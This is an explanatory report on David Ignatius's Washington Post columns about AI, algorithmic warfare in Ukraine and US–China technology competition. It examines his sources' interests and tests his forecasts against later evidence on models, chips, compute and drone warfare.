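# David Ignatius's Washington Post columns on AI, warfare and US–China competition

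## Who Ignatius is and where his information comes from

David Ignatius (born 1950) is an American journalist and novelist who writes a foreign affairs column for The Washington Post. Since at least 2018 he has used it to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) is a strategic contest with China that the United States could lose, that software is changing how armies fight, and that the Pentagon and the CIA adopt new technology too slowly. He is not an engineer and does not test the systems he writes about. Generals, ministers and company executives describe or show them to him, so the columns' reliability depends a good deal on who these people are and what they want.

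Ignatius grew up close to the world he covers. His father, Paul, came to Washington in 1961 to join the Kennedy administration and later became secretary of the Navy. In the Washington Examiner's 2009 profile, *David Ignatius*, he joked that anyone who threw a rock in his boyhood neighbourhood would probably hit a CIA officer's house. After Harvard and Cambridge, he spent ten years at The Wall Street Journal, covering steelworkers in Pittsburgh, then the Middle East, and finally diplomacy. He moved to the Post in 1986 to edit its Sunday Outlook section and later ran its foreign and business news.

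The column began in January 1999, according to the International Center for Journalists' biography *David Ignatius, The Washington Post*, though the Aspen Security Forum's *David Ignatius* gives 1998. It has mostly appeared twice a week since then. Ignatius still writes it; RealClearPolitics' *Ukraine, Russia and the Need for De-Escalation* (2026) links to his Post column of 19 November 2026.

He has also published twelve spy novels, the first of which grew out of his reporting. In early 1983 he wrote in the Journal that the CIA had secretly cultivated the Palestine Liberation Organization's intelligence chief. He knew that Robert Ames was the officer behind the operation, but he recalls on his website that he left the name out because printing it might have got Ames killed. Two months later a truck bomb at the American embassy in Beirut killed Ames, and Arabs who had known him began telling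 Ignatius stories that he felt he could use only in fiction. Before he wrote about the race between the United States and China in AI, he wrote *The Quantum Spy* (2017), a novel about their race to build a quantum computer.

### A column made mostly of reporting

In the Mirror-Spectator's *David Ignatius* (2023), an interview with an Armenian-American newspaper, Ignatius says, "I am an opinion columnist, but I don't often have strong opinions." He tries to tell readers something they don't know in every column. His columns are usually long stretches of reporting with a few sentences of first-person judgement, and readers need to separate the two before holding him to a prediction. *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine*, his December 2022 column from Kyiv, contains both. Gen. Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tells him that the combination of will and technology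 will give the Ukrainians a decisive advantage. Ignatius agrees about the effect of technology and adds his own judgement that Russia probably cannot win the war.

The Washington Post Writers Group sells the column to other papers. By ICFJ's count, more than 600 received it in its early years, which is why so many of the columns survive as reprints, some of them in translation. In September 2026, the Argentine daily La Nación published *La ausencia de Estados Unidos está propiciando la guerra que más teme* (Ignatius, 2026), on why Europe needs American leadership against Russia.

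However, copies of his columns are not always faithful. The blog The Lowdown reprinted his January 2026 column under its own headline, *Ukraine, Palantir Partner On "Unconquerable" War-Changing AI Air Defense* (2026), and opened with a condensed version of his text. Ignatius had written that new AI-guided interceptors "could" let Ukraine fight on indefinitely, but the condensed version drops the "could".

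The columns that matter most here, in order:

- 2018: an early column on AI as a field in which China could overtake the United States.
- September 2022: a column on a report about technology competition with China from a group led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.
- December 2022: two columns following a visit to Kyiv, one on the targeting software in use there and one on how such software developed over the previous decade.
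- 2025: *A Band of Innovators Reimagines the Spy Game for a World with No Cover*, on the CIA and AI, which he discussed on a podcast episode, TechStuff's *The Story*.
- January 2026: a second report from Kyiv, on a Ukrainian project to train air-defence AI on the country's war data.
- May 2026: a column written after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, arguing that China is weaker, and America stronger, than the summit made them look.

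Schmidt founded and funds his group, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which campaigns for American technology policy aimed at China. The software in the Kyiv columns comes from Palantir, an American company whose products combine data from many sources into a single view. Palantir began by building counterterrorism tools with the CIA. Alex Karp runs it, and its co-founder Peter Thiel, a prominent backer of Donald Trump, has been its biggest funder from the beginning.

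Ignatius calls the fighting that Palantir's software makes possible "algorithmic warfare", or sometimes "algorithm war". The software lays images and readings from satellites, drones and people on the ground over a digital map, and AI helps to analyse them and pick out enemy positions. The software then helps an officer choose a missile, a gun or a drone. After the strike, another drone looks at the damage, and the result goes back into the system to improve the next prediction. Soldiers call the whole sequence, from detection to damage check, the kill chain. Humans still make decisions in this sequence, and Ignatius says plainly that this is not an automated battlefield.

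Ignatius credits the phrase "algorithmic warfare" to Karp. The Pentagon used it earlier, in the official name of Project Maven, the programme it began in 2017 to find targets in imagery with AI. So Ignatius took up vocabulary that the buyers and sellers of these systems had supplied.

### Whom he quotes, and what they could gain

Serving officials give the columns their authority. Milley spoke to Ignatius while Washington was arming Ukraine, and a column that credited Western technology with Ukrainian successes could only help the case for more aid. Mykhailo Fedorov appears in both Kyiv reports, as minister of digital transformation in 2022 and as defence minister in 2026. Ignatius reports that Fedorov persuaded President Zelensky in 2022 to seek help from Palantir and from Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, so Fedorov is vouching for his own policy when he praises the results.

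Ukrainian officials also have to consider how Moscow will read what they tell Ignatius. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, the incubator that coordinates Ukraine's defence start-ups, told him that the war stops once the enemy sees that it cannot reach its political goals. When Ignatius writes in a widely reprinted column that Ukraine is about to become unconquerable, he contributes slightly to that end, whether or not the interceptors work. He does not hide this use of his reporting, and he sometimes sends such messages himself. He closes the January 2026 column by wondering whether Vladimir Putin will reconsider his bet, and in 2022 he presented the Kyiv demonstration as a message to China to "think twice" about attacking Taiwan.

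Former officials can speak more bluntly because they no longer answer to a minister or president. Two who matter for the China columns are Robert Work, who set up Project Maven as deputy defence secretary, and Mac Thornberry, a Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Work has an interest in defending Maven, and both men have served on the board of advisers of the SCSP, which issues Schmidt's warnings, so their support for those warnings is not independent.

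The company leaders' interest is the easiest to see. Karp told Ignatius by email that having advanced algorithmic warfare systems amounts to having tactical nuclear weapons against an enemy with only conventional ones. That claim is a strong advertisement for Palantir, which sells to armies. Louis Mosley, the Palantir executive vice president who has overseen its work in Ukraine since 2022, also benefits when that work is described as a success. Schmidt's position is more mixed. He wants to change government policy and may well believe all his warnings, but he has also invested in AI and military drones, and the policies he recommends would enlarge the market for both.

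These people also know one another. After he retired, Milley wrote an essay on future wars with Schmidt. Ignatius moves in the same circles. The Aspen Institute's *David Ignatius* lists him as a member of the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum for officials, former officials and executives, and he appeared at an SCSP event in 2024. Such ties are ordinary for a Washington columnist, but they mean that when a general, an ex-official and an executive all tell him the same thing, he may be hearing one shared opinion rather than three independent ones.

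### How he got into the room

For the 2022 column, Ignatius met a senior Palantir team that was visiting the company's Kyiv office. He writes that the team agreed to show him the technology "with the approval of Karp". He discloses that two Ukrainian officers took part under false names, and that at least one wore a uniform with the insignia removed. He also says that he was watching a demonstration for a visiting journalist, not a working operations centre. He describes the larger system, which NATO partners ran from a command post outside Ukraine and which handled classified data, but doesn't claim to have seen it. Some of Fedorov's statements were replies to written questions, and Karp's came by email, which gave them time to polish their answers and left Ignatius little chance to interrupt.

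In January 2026 he travelled to Kyiv with Mosley. Fedorov told him of a plan to stop Russia in the skies, and a few minutes later the minister signed the air-defence data agreement with Palantir. Ignatius notes in the column that the Post paid his share of the trip's cost.

That payment means the company did not give him a free trip, but it does less to address how the things he saw were chosen. A reporter who arrives with a vendor's executive, on the weekend the vendor signs a contract, will mostly meet people who are pleased about the contract. The column's sources fit this pattern. Its named speakers on the technology are Fedorov and Hrytseniuk, the growth figures for the Ukrainian arms industry come from Brave1, and unnamed Ukrainian officials vouch for the interceptor's reliability. The column includes no outside engineer's view on whether the plan can work in the six months it mentions.

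### The charge that he defers to officials

Critics complained about Ignatius's closeness to power long before he wrote about AI. In January 2009 he praised President-elect Barack Obama for opposing investigations of past CIA wrongdoing, and said this would disappoint "liberal score-settlers". Glenn Greenwald replied in Salon (2009) that Ignatius was a "spokesman for the Washington establishment's most conventional wisdom". Greenwald's explanation was that journalists who had backed the Bush administration's policies could not call for prosecutions without indicting themselves.

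In July 2009 the attorney general was considering whether to appoint a prosecutor to investigate the CIA's harsh interrogations of al-Qaeda prisoners. Ignatius (2009), in *Kicking The CIA (Again)*, feared that foreigners watching America "lacerate its intelligence service" would conclude that Americans were "just plain nuts". The next day Goodman (2009), in *WPost's Ignatius Defends CIA Crimes*, called Ignatius the mainstream media's apologist for the agency. Melvin Goodman's opinion carries some weight because he worked as a CIA analyst for 25 years.

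Goodman's most specific criticism of Ignatius is in CounterPunch's *The Washington Post's David Ignatius Remains the Leading Apologist for the CIA* (2025), and concerns the intelligence agencies' annual assessment of threats to the United States. Ignatius had written that the analysts gave priority to Trump's concerns but were not, so far as he could tell, "fudging the facts". Goodman answers that climate change no longer appeared in the document and that its language on Russia had softened, and he quotes the old and new wording on Russia. The Russia point counts against Ignatius, who had called the underlying analysis consistent with the year before. The missing climate section is less damaging, since Ignatius had conceded that priorities shift with whoever holds power. There, the two men disagree about whether such a shift is tolerable.

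A year later, CounterPunch's *The Washington Post’s David Ignatius Underestimates Xi Jinping* (2026) broadened the complaint, arguing that journalists, "particularly Ignatius", had become beholden to official sources and did too little to protect contrarians. This essay is weaker because much of its evidence concerns the Post's editorials and its owner, Jeff Bezos, and a columnist isn't responsible for either.

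Ignatius told the Washington Examiner that he writes about the CIA "with some sympathy" because he thinks a strong intelligence service makes disastrous wars less likely. But he does not appear to simply repeat what the agency would like. He criticised the Bush administration's interrogation methods as early as 2004. In the Kyiv column he reports objections to Palantir, including that US immigration authorities used its software to help track undocumented immigrants. He also asks what happens when such tools serve bad wars, or when someone turns them against the governments that helped create them. But he quotes no critic of the company by name, while he includes Karp's reply.

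Ignatius's prize for his Khashoggi columns is the best evidence of his independence, though it is stronger evidence against Greenwald's criticism than against Goodman's. After Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a fellow Post columnist, in 2018, Ignatius wrote nine columns on the Saudi crown prince's likely role. LIU, the university that gives the George Polk Awards, honoured him and his colleague Karen Attiah for demanding accountability from Riyadh and candour from the Trump administration. A spokesman for the establishment would not challenge a president and an allied government in this way. But according to the award citation, American intelligence agencies had themselves established the link to the prince, so Ignatius was defying the White House on a point where the agencies agreed with him.

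Ignatius at first supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq. To his credit, he said in 2009, "I wish I had some of those columns back." Good access to well-placed sources does not prevent this kind of error, because they can be confident, agree with one another, and still be wrong.

Ignatius has described the weakness in his reliance on sources more precisely than his critics have. He told the Mirror-Spectator that the hardest thing for a columnist like him is the danger of "writing for your sources". He mainly meant adopting their agenda rather than flattering them, so that he writes about the sometimes narrow questions that occupy them and loses sight of what concerns the country as a whole.

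The AI columns fit that description better than they fit Goodman's. Ignatius's contacts make him very good at finding out early what the people who build and buy these systems believe and plan to do next. In December 2022 he described in detail a digital campaign that, by his account, nobody had reported in detail before, and few other journalists could have arranged to see it. But the columns lack sources with no stake in whether the systems work. Both Kyiv columns rely on people who make, fund or use the software to say how well it works, and the 2022 column relies on a Ukrainian officer for its account of Russia's failure to build a rival system. Neither column gives an error rate, an independent trial or a competing supplier's view, and neither discusses how often the software picks the wrong target.

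## Is the United States in an AI race with China that it could lose?

In 2018 Ignatius argued that the United States had strong AI companies but no national plan, while China's government had clear goals for the technology and funded them. If Washington kept drifting, China could win. In 2022 he relayed the same argument from a report. He has never claimed that China has already won, and by May 2026 he sounded much less worried.

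### Two warnings and a reassurance

In *China's application of AI should be a Sputnik moment for the U.S*, Ignatius (2018) reported that leaders at a conference of business and military experts agreed that China's rapid use of AI should spur America to act, as Sputnik had. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Americans who had assumed they led the world in technology responded by founding NASA and spending heavily on science teaching.

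Most of his evidence concerned organisation. Congress had voted for a national AI commission that did not yet exist, and the Pentagon had a new AI centre, but critics thought its $1.75 billion over six years was far too little. Amy Webb, who was about to publish a book on the largest AI companies, told him that American AI had "no quarterback" and that China was "the OPEC of data", because a state that watches everyone collects endless records for training machines. Ashton Carter, a former defence secretary, suggested an AI tsar. Ignatius himself wrote that America, with its politics so broken and its people so split, "isn't going to win the race anywhere, except down". The Day, a Connecticut newspaper, reprinted the column under a stronger headline, *China's lead on AI catching U.S. unprepared*, although Ignatius wrote that America had the early lead.

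The second warning came from Eric Schmidt's group, the SCSP. *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?* relays the group's September 2022 report, including a section on what losing would look like. In that scenario, China captures trillions of dollars from the next wave of technology. Countries that depend on Chinese systems, including some American allies, come under Beijing's influence. The open internet suffers, the American military loses its technological edge, and China annexes Taiwan and cuts off supplies of microelectronics. Thornberry, who had advised Schmidt on the report, told Ignatius, "If we continue on the current path, we lose." The proposed remedy was industrial policy, with government money and direction for chosen technologies, on a larger scale than the semiconductor subsidies Congress had just passed.

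Ignatius did not fully endorse this. He wrote that such scenarios might overstate China's advantage, since its growth was slowing, its population was ageing, and its government had shaken its own technology companies with clumsy interventions. He said it was "hard to say" whether America was really losing. He valued the report as a reminder of the consequences if optimists were wrong, a much weaker claim than Thornberry's.

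The third column followed President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Many observers thought Xi had come out ahead. CSIS's *A Summit of Equals* (2026), for instance, took Trump's retreat from challenging Chinese trade policy as an admission that Washington had little leverage. In *America Keeps Falling Uphill*, Ignatius (2026) imagined an analyst at China's Ministry of State Security who has to tell his minister the truth about the two countries. In Ignatius's view, "China isn't as strong as it appeared in Beijing, and America isn't as weak." An unsigned summary of the column lists the American strengths as a resilient economy, alliances, innovation, a healthier demographic outlook and cultural influence. The summary does not mention AI, so the column bears on the AI race mainly through his view of American innovation in general.

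Two of those strengths, alliances and soft power, are open to dispute. Czin (2026), in *An America adrift risks falling behind China*, published on the same day, argued that future administrations will not be able to count on them as their predecessors did. Both men may be right about the past, but they disagree about whether the Trump years have used up these strengths.

### Did he change his mind?

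In December 2022, three months after relaying a forecast in which China takes Taiwan, Ignatius wrote, after seeing targeting software demonstrated in Kyiv, that Western systems of this kind should make China "think twice" about attacking the island. The two views are compatible, because a country can have the best battlefield software today and still lose its industrial lead over the next decade. The September forecast came from Schmidt's group and covered developments years ahead, in fields from chips to synthetic biology. The December judgement was Ignatius's own and concerned software that an army was already using.

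The deterrence claim also has weaknesses, though. The software had helped Ukraine against Russia, which by Ignatius's account had failed to build a rival system. His 2018 column presented China as the country applying AI fastest to military problems, so there was little reason to expect China to be as unprepared as Russia. Western weapons also reached Ukraine overland from NATO countries, while Taiwan is an island that could not be supplied that way during a blockade. China has not invaded Taiwan since, but nobody outside Beijing can say whether software is part of the reason.

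He does seem to have changed his mind about the effect of politics. In 2018 he thought that a divided country with weak public leadership could not win. The country stayed divided, but its companies kept their lead in the best models and chips, and by 2026 he was writing that America keeps "falling uphill". He had listed a "smart, dynamic private sector", which turned out to matter most, among the national strengths in 2018, but he had expected bad government to cancel it out.

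### The case against calling it a race

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks the idea of a race "flattens everything". In Brookings' podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he says the two countries want different things. American labs are competing with one another to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any mental work a person can. Beijing wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. R. David Edelman, formerly the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, adds that in Washington the race is more often a justification for policy than the reason for it. He thinks power will come from spreading AI through the economy, and warns that a model can top every benchmark and still sit unused in a lab.

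This objection applies more strongly to politicians who talk about AGI than to Ignatius, whose 2018 column was about China's application of AI to cars, planes and offices, which is close to what Chan describes. But he too assumed that somebody would win. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, rejects that assumption, arguing against the Trump administration's 2025 action plan that neither country can achieve true dominance and that AI is not a contest with one finish line. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, also questions it in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*. If the two countries reached AGI six months apart, he asks, what would happen in those six months to put the winner in a categorically different position?

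People who believe the race has a finish line argue that whoever reaches it first would gain a decisive advantage and keep it. This idea spread among Biden's officials after ChatGPT appeared and strengthened the case for restricting China's access to chips. Nobody has shown that it is true. A short lead could still matter for more ordinary reasons. Chan himself wants America to keep one in cyber capabilities, because he does not want China to be the first to have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and to test it on American defences.

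A third criticism concerns the role of AI companies in promoting the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they used China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. It reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project", and that one of the officials later decided this was a sales pitch. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that America must win "the AI War". But China's main national plan for AI does not mention AGI, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require.

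Ignatius took both of his warnings from this circle, whose members had a motive to exaggerate. That motive does not prove that they did, and Transformer allows that some of them are sincere. SparkCognition, an AI company, sponsored the 2018 conference, as Ignatius told his readers. Transformer names Schmidt's group among those that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. In 2022 Ignatius reported the complaint that Schmidt and his allies were advancing their industry's interests, but he gave the report's answer and did not pursue the complaint further.

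Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, complains in CounterPunch that by May 2026 Ignatius was instead underrating China. America's submarines, fighters and missiles need Chinese rare-earth minerals and the magnets made from them. An F-35 fighter takes 900 pounds of rare earths, and an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer takes more than 5,000. When Beijing threatened to restrict supplies in 2025, Trump backed away from his tariffs. Froman, an establishment figure, also takes the threat seriously. Under the controls it announced in autumn 2025, China claimed authority over any product containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese heavy rare earths, wherever it was made.

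Goodman is right that China has this leverage, and none of the strengths Ignatius lists would make up for a lack of magnets. But the leverage comes from control over materials, which a country can have without leading in AI. The United States has comparable leverage through advanced chips. Goodman expects the imbalance between the two countries to grow, but he considers only the part that favours China.

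### The figures in late 2026

The United States is months ahead of China in the most capable models. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a public leaderboard of text models and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

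The headline overstated the case. Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, but beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. In the government centre's preliminary tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Still, DW (2026) estimates that China was once as much as five years behind and now trails by a few months. The 2018 warning was right that China would gain ground quickly, though wrong if it meant that China would be ahead by now.

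The gap in computing power is far wider. Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much power the equipment inside could draw, and used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were probably in the racks. They put Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

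Comparing one pair of sites doesn't show how the two countries compare overall. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi's *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) counted data centres of every kind and found over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap. But gigawatts measure electricity, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's. There is also computing power that nobody has counted properly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

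Electricity is the input China has plenty of. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think its enormous power-building programme could help it narrow the gap, and Edelman agrees that China has more spare capacity and is adding more. At Horinger, though, a lack of power is not what holds Huawei back.

China is well behind the United States in AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia, and that Huawei's best chip has a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. On these figures, Nvidia will add roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, and the paper projects that Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030. Part of the problem is high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia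 has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. That falls to 11 times in 2028, but by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei does, up from nearly three times in 2026.

These numbers count against two ideas in the 2018 column. The scarce input turned out to be chips, not data as Webb had expected. And a command economy has not been able to outspend a market one. Edelman suspects that the free cash of Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon exceeds what the Chinese Communist Party can direct at AI, though he invites others to check the sums.

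The 2018 warning is best supported in industry. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to Froman. Chan expects China to innovate faster in robots, drones and driverless vehicles because it makes most of the parts and has the factories to test them in. Each working robot also produces data for training the next one. The number of robots is only a rough measure of AI, since many repeat a fixed movement, and China would buy more anyway because it has the largest manufacturing sector. Even so, this is the "rapid application" that worried people at Ignatius's conference, and America is well behind China at it in factories.

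Ignatius most feared a Chinese lead in military uses of AI, but public evidence cannot show whether China is ahead there. Neither army publishes how well its targeting software works, and budgets show only how much is spent. Edelman worries less about who is ahead than about an accident, such as a downed plane or a misfiring air-defence system, in which AI has played a part that neither government can explain and both have too little time to talk. That worry complicates the "think twice" argument, because software that speeds up targeting may discourage an attack but also shortens the time in which somebody could stop a war that neither side wants.

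### Scoring a warning that changed policy

Schmidt's group forecast that America would fall behind "absent targeted action". The Biden administration took such action in October 2022, a month after the column, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Several things Ignatius wished for in his 2018 column also happened. Congress's AI commission began work with Schmidt as chair, the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Trump appointed David Sacks as AI tsar.

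So the future Thornberry described, in which America stays on its 2022 path, never happened. One would expect an American lead in 2026 if he was right and Washington listened, but also if he was wrong from the beginning. People who issue such warnings can claim credit for any good outcome, and Ignatius's readers should not grant it automatically.

The report cast doubt on whether the United States could "close" its technology gaps with China, which implies that America was already behind. For AI models, this was wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months later, and Chinese companies have been catching up with American ones since. The report also called for a national plan, but most of the money behind the American lead came from companies competing with each other.

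The chip controls are better evidence for the view that policy mattered. Somala and Bye trace much of Huawei's lag to them, because its manufacturer cannot buy the machines that print the densest chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Chan accepts that the controls are slowing Chinese labs now, but points out that they have also pushed Beijing into trying to rebuild the entire semiconductor supply chain at home, which no country has done before. If Beijing succeeds, the controls will have helped to end the American lead that they protected in the 2020s.

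## What he claimed about AI in Ukraine, and what happened

Ignatius's claims about Ukraine are easier to check than his warnings about US–China competition, which has no agreed end. They concern a particular war and, in one case, include a deadline. In December 2022 he wrote that with Western targeting software helping Ukraine's troops, "the Russians probably cannot win this war." In January 2026 he reported that Ukraine might have the framework of a nationwide autonomous air defence within six months.

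### The kill chain, from satellite to damage report

In Kyiv, Ignatius watched a technician run Palantir's software on a laptop for two Ukrainian officers. It showed the front at Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, where a few hundred yards separated the two armies. The kill chain starts with data, including commercial satellites' ordinary photographs, radar images taken through cloud, and thermal images that reveal artillery fire. One picture on the laptop, of a Russian tank seen through a picket fence, came from a Ukrainian spy. With all of this on one map, an officer can pick a target and a weapon. A drone's report on the damage then goes back into the system.

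Because this was a demonstration, Ignatius saw the map and the images but did not watch anyone choose a target or fire at it. The Kyiv version had fewer sensors and AI tools than the one NATO partners ran outside Ukraine, partly because of secrecy rules. The NATO version used the same Palantir platform and sent enemy locations to Ukrainian commanders.

His main example is Kherson, the southern city that Ukraine recaptured in November 2022. Palantir estimated that about 40 commercial satellites would pass over the area in 24 hours. It normally used fewer than a dozen satellite companies, but could draw on 306 commercial satellites able to focus to 3.3 metres. This coverage is impressive but not continuous. Forty passes a day means one every 36 minutes on average, which is long enough for a lorry to drive away unseen. If 3.3 metres is the size of a pixel, a tank fills about two of them. Such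 an image can show an officer where to look, but he needs a sharper one, a drone or a witness to know what is there. The software was useful because it brought these sources together. Fedorov told Ignatius that civilian witnesses had sent in 453,000 reports through a secure chat system called eVorog.

Ignatius attributes Ukraine's success at Kherson to its precise knowledge of Russian movements and its accurate long-range fire. Software provided the first, but the second came from HIMARS rocket launchers that the United States had sent that summer. Ukraine used them to wreck the bridges that supplied the Russian garrison, which had the Dnieper River at its back. Good targeting data made the rockets more useful, but the battle does not show how much either would have achieved alone.

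### Was he right that Russia could not win?

Ignatius also wrote in the column that Russia had tried to build its own electronic battlefield tools "with little success". He thought the war's main lesson was that a motivated partner can win if the West gives it the technology, and he argued that the Afghan army had collapsed because it lacked that motivation. Karp compared Palantir's systems to tactical nuclear weapons, and Ignatius neither endorsed nor questioned the comparison.

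The fighting in 2023 counts heavily against Karp's comparison of the software to tactical nuclear weapons. In May Russia captured Bakhmut, the city shown on the laptop screen. In June Ukraine launched a counteroffensive towards the Sea of Azov, with Western tanks and NATO intelligence as well as the software, and advanced only a few miles. An army with tactical nuclear weapons would expect to do better against one without them. The Russians had laid deep minefields, which the software could find but not clear. That November Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, wrote in The Economist that the war had reached a stalemate because each army could see everything the other was doing. Ignatius had expected this surveillance to favour Ukraine, but once both sides had it, it mostly favoured whichever side was defending.

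Ignatius's account of Russia's tools may have been fair in 2022, but it went out of date. He reported that Russian units had trouble sharing data and could not connect to Starlink. They later did connect, and according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, Starlink helped Russian forces hit Ukrainian supply routes far behind the front until SpaceX blocked them on 1 February 2026. Russia also built the Lancet, an attack drone that uses smuggled Nvidia modules to home in on targets by itself. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, relays Russia's claim that 77.7 percent of Lancets were hitting their targets by mid-2024. Russia has the most reason to inflate that figure, but a Lancet did destroy a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun in January 2026, so the weapon does work.

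Jamming further reduced Ukraine's advantage. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%. Ukraine has responded with drones that need no radio link for the last part of the flight. The Insider's *General AI*, a survey from August 2026, describes one called the Hornet, made by Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy. It locks on to a target from 300 to 500 metres away, and if it loses contact with its operator, it picks a target and attacks on its own. Ignatius wrote in 2022 that Ukraine was not an automated battlefield, but by 2026 parts of it had become one.

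The will to fight has also proved less dependable than Ignatius suggested. In January 2026 Fedorov confirmed that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men were accused of avoiding service, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine is leading a military revolution but needs more Western support*. A country can be determined to resist and still run short of people willing to fight in the trenches. Drones and software can replace some soldiers, which makes technology more important in one respect than Ignatius thought, but they cannot hold a town.

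Nobody can say with confidence how much the software contributed to Ukraine's survival, because it arrived together with rockets, artillery and NATO intelligence, and there is no comparable army that fought without it. Palantir's share is even harder to isolate because Ukraine had been developing its own battlefield system, Delta, since 2016. Ignatius mentions Delta only briefly. Karp now says that Ukrainian developers have built one of the most advanced targeting systems in the world, and The Insider reports that Ukrainians did most of the work, with some support from Palantir. One of the officers at the 2022 demonstration told Ignatius that by the end of the war "we will be selling software to Palantir." She may have been close to right, since Karp considers such systems a unique Ukrainian export.

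There is better evidence for the software's role in Ukraine's long-range strikes. Since March 2026 Ukrainian forces have regularly reported hitting targets 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres from the front, and Fedorov has said that Palantir's systems help to plan such attacks. Ukrainian military intelligence also uses a platform called PRISMA, which studies where Russia intercepted earlier drones and works out routes around its defences. PRISMA thus carries out the last step of Ignatius's kill chain, using the results of one attack to plan the next. The suggestion that it contains Palantir software comes from a pro-war Russian Telegram channel, so it is uncertain.

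Whether his forecast was right depends on what "win" means. If it means taking Kyiv and ending Ukraine's independence, Russia has failed in almost five years of war, and Ignatius was right when many people still expected otherwise. If Russia can win by keeping the land it occupies and making Ukraine sign it away, the question is still open. Russian forces were advancing at the start of 2026, but by July, The Irish Times' *Volodymyr Zelenskiy dismisses Ukraine's defence minister* (2026) described a "dramatic improvement" in Ukraine's position.

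Ignatius did not define the word. Elsewhere in the column he went further than predicting that Russia would fail, writing that David was beating Goliath and that a partner like Ukraine could win. Ukraine has not won in that sense, and by January 2026 the officials he interviewed were no longer promising that it would, but spoke of making the country "unconquerable".

### Training an air defence on the war

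When Ignatius returned to Kyiv that month, Russian strikes on power and heating plants had left many homes without heat in freezing weather. He thought Ukraine had reached parity on the ground but was still weak in the air, where it faced up to 1,000 missiles and drones a night. He described the Dataroom as the remedy, and it was for this project that Fedorov signed the agreement with Palantir on 18 January.

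Ukraine had collected millions of images and sensor readings during four years of attacks. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine and Palantir Aim to Build a Nationwide AI Air-Defense Framework* that the plan was to use them to train AI models that would predict Russian strikes and guide cheap interceptor drones to their targets. For guidance, developers train a computer vision model on many images of Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers, until it can recognise them in new images. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, real footage matters because it covers the different weather, times of day and types of sensor involved in combat. Companies must pass a security check and train their models inside a protected system, so that they can use the data without taking it away.

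The argument for interceptors is mainly about cost. A defender who fires expensive missiles at cheap drones can lose financially even if every missile hits. Officials told Ignatius that their Octopus interceptor cost a few thousand dollars, had a radius of nearly 200 kilometres and could destroy Shaheds that cost much more. Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, called this "trading pawns for rooks". He was promoting his own project, but the Pentagon soon gave the argument some independent support. Livingstone (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that America and its allies asked Ukraine for help in March after using up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days.

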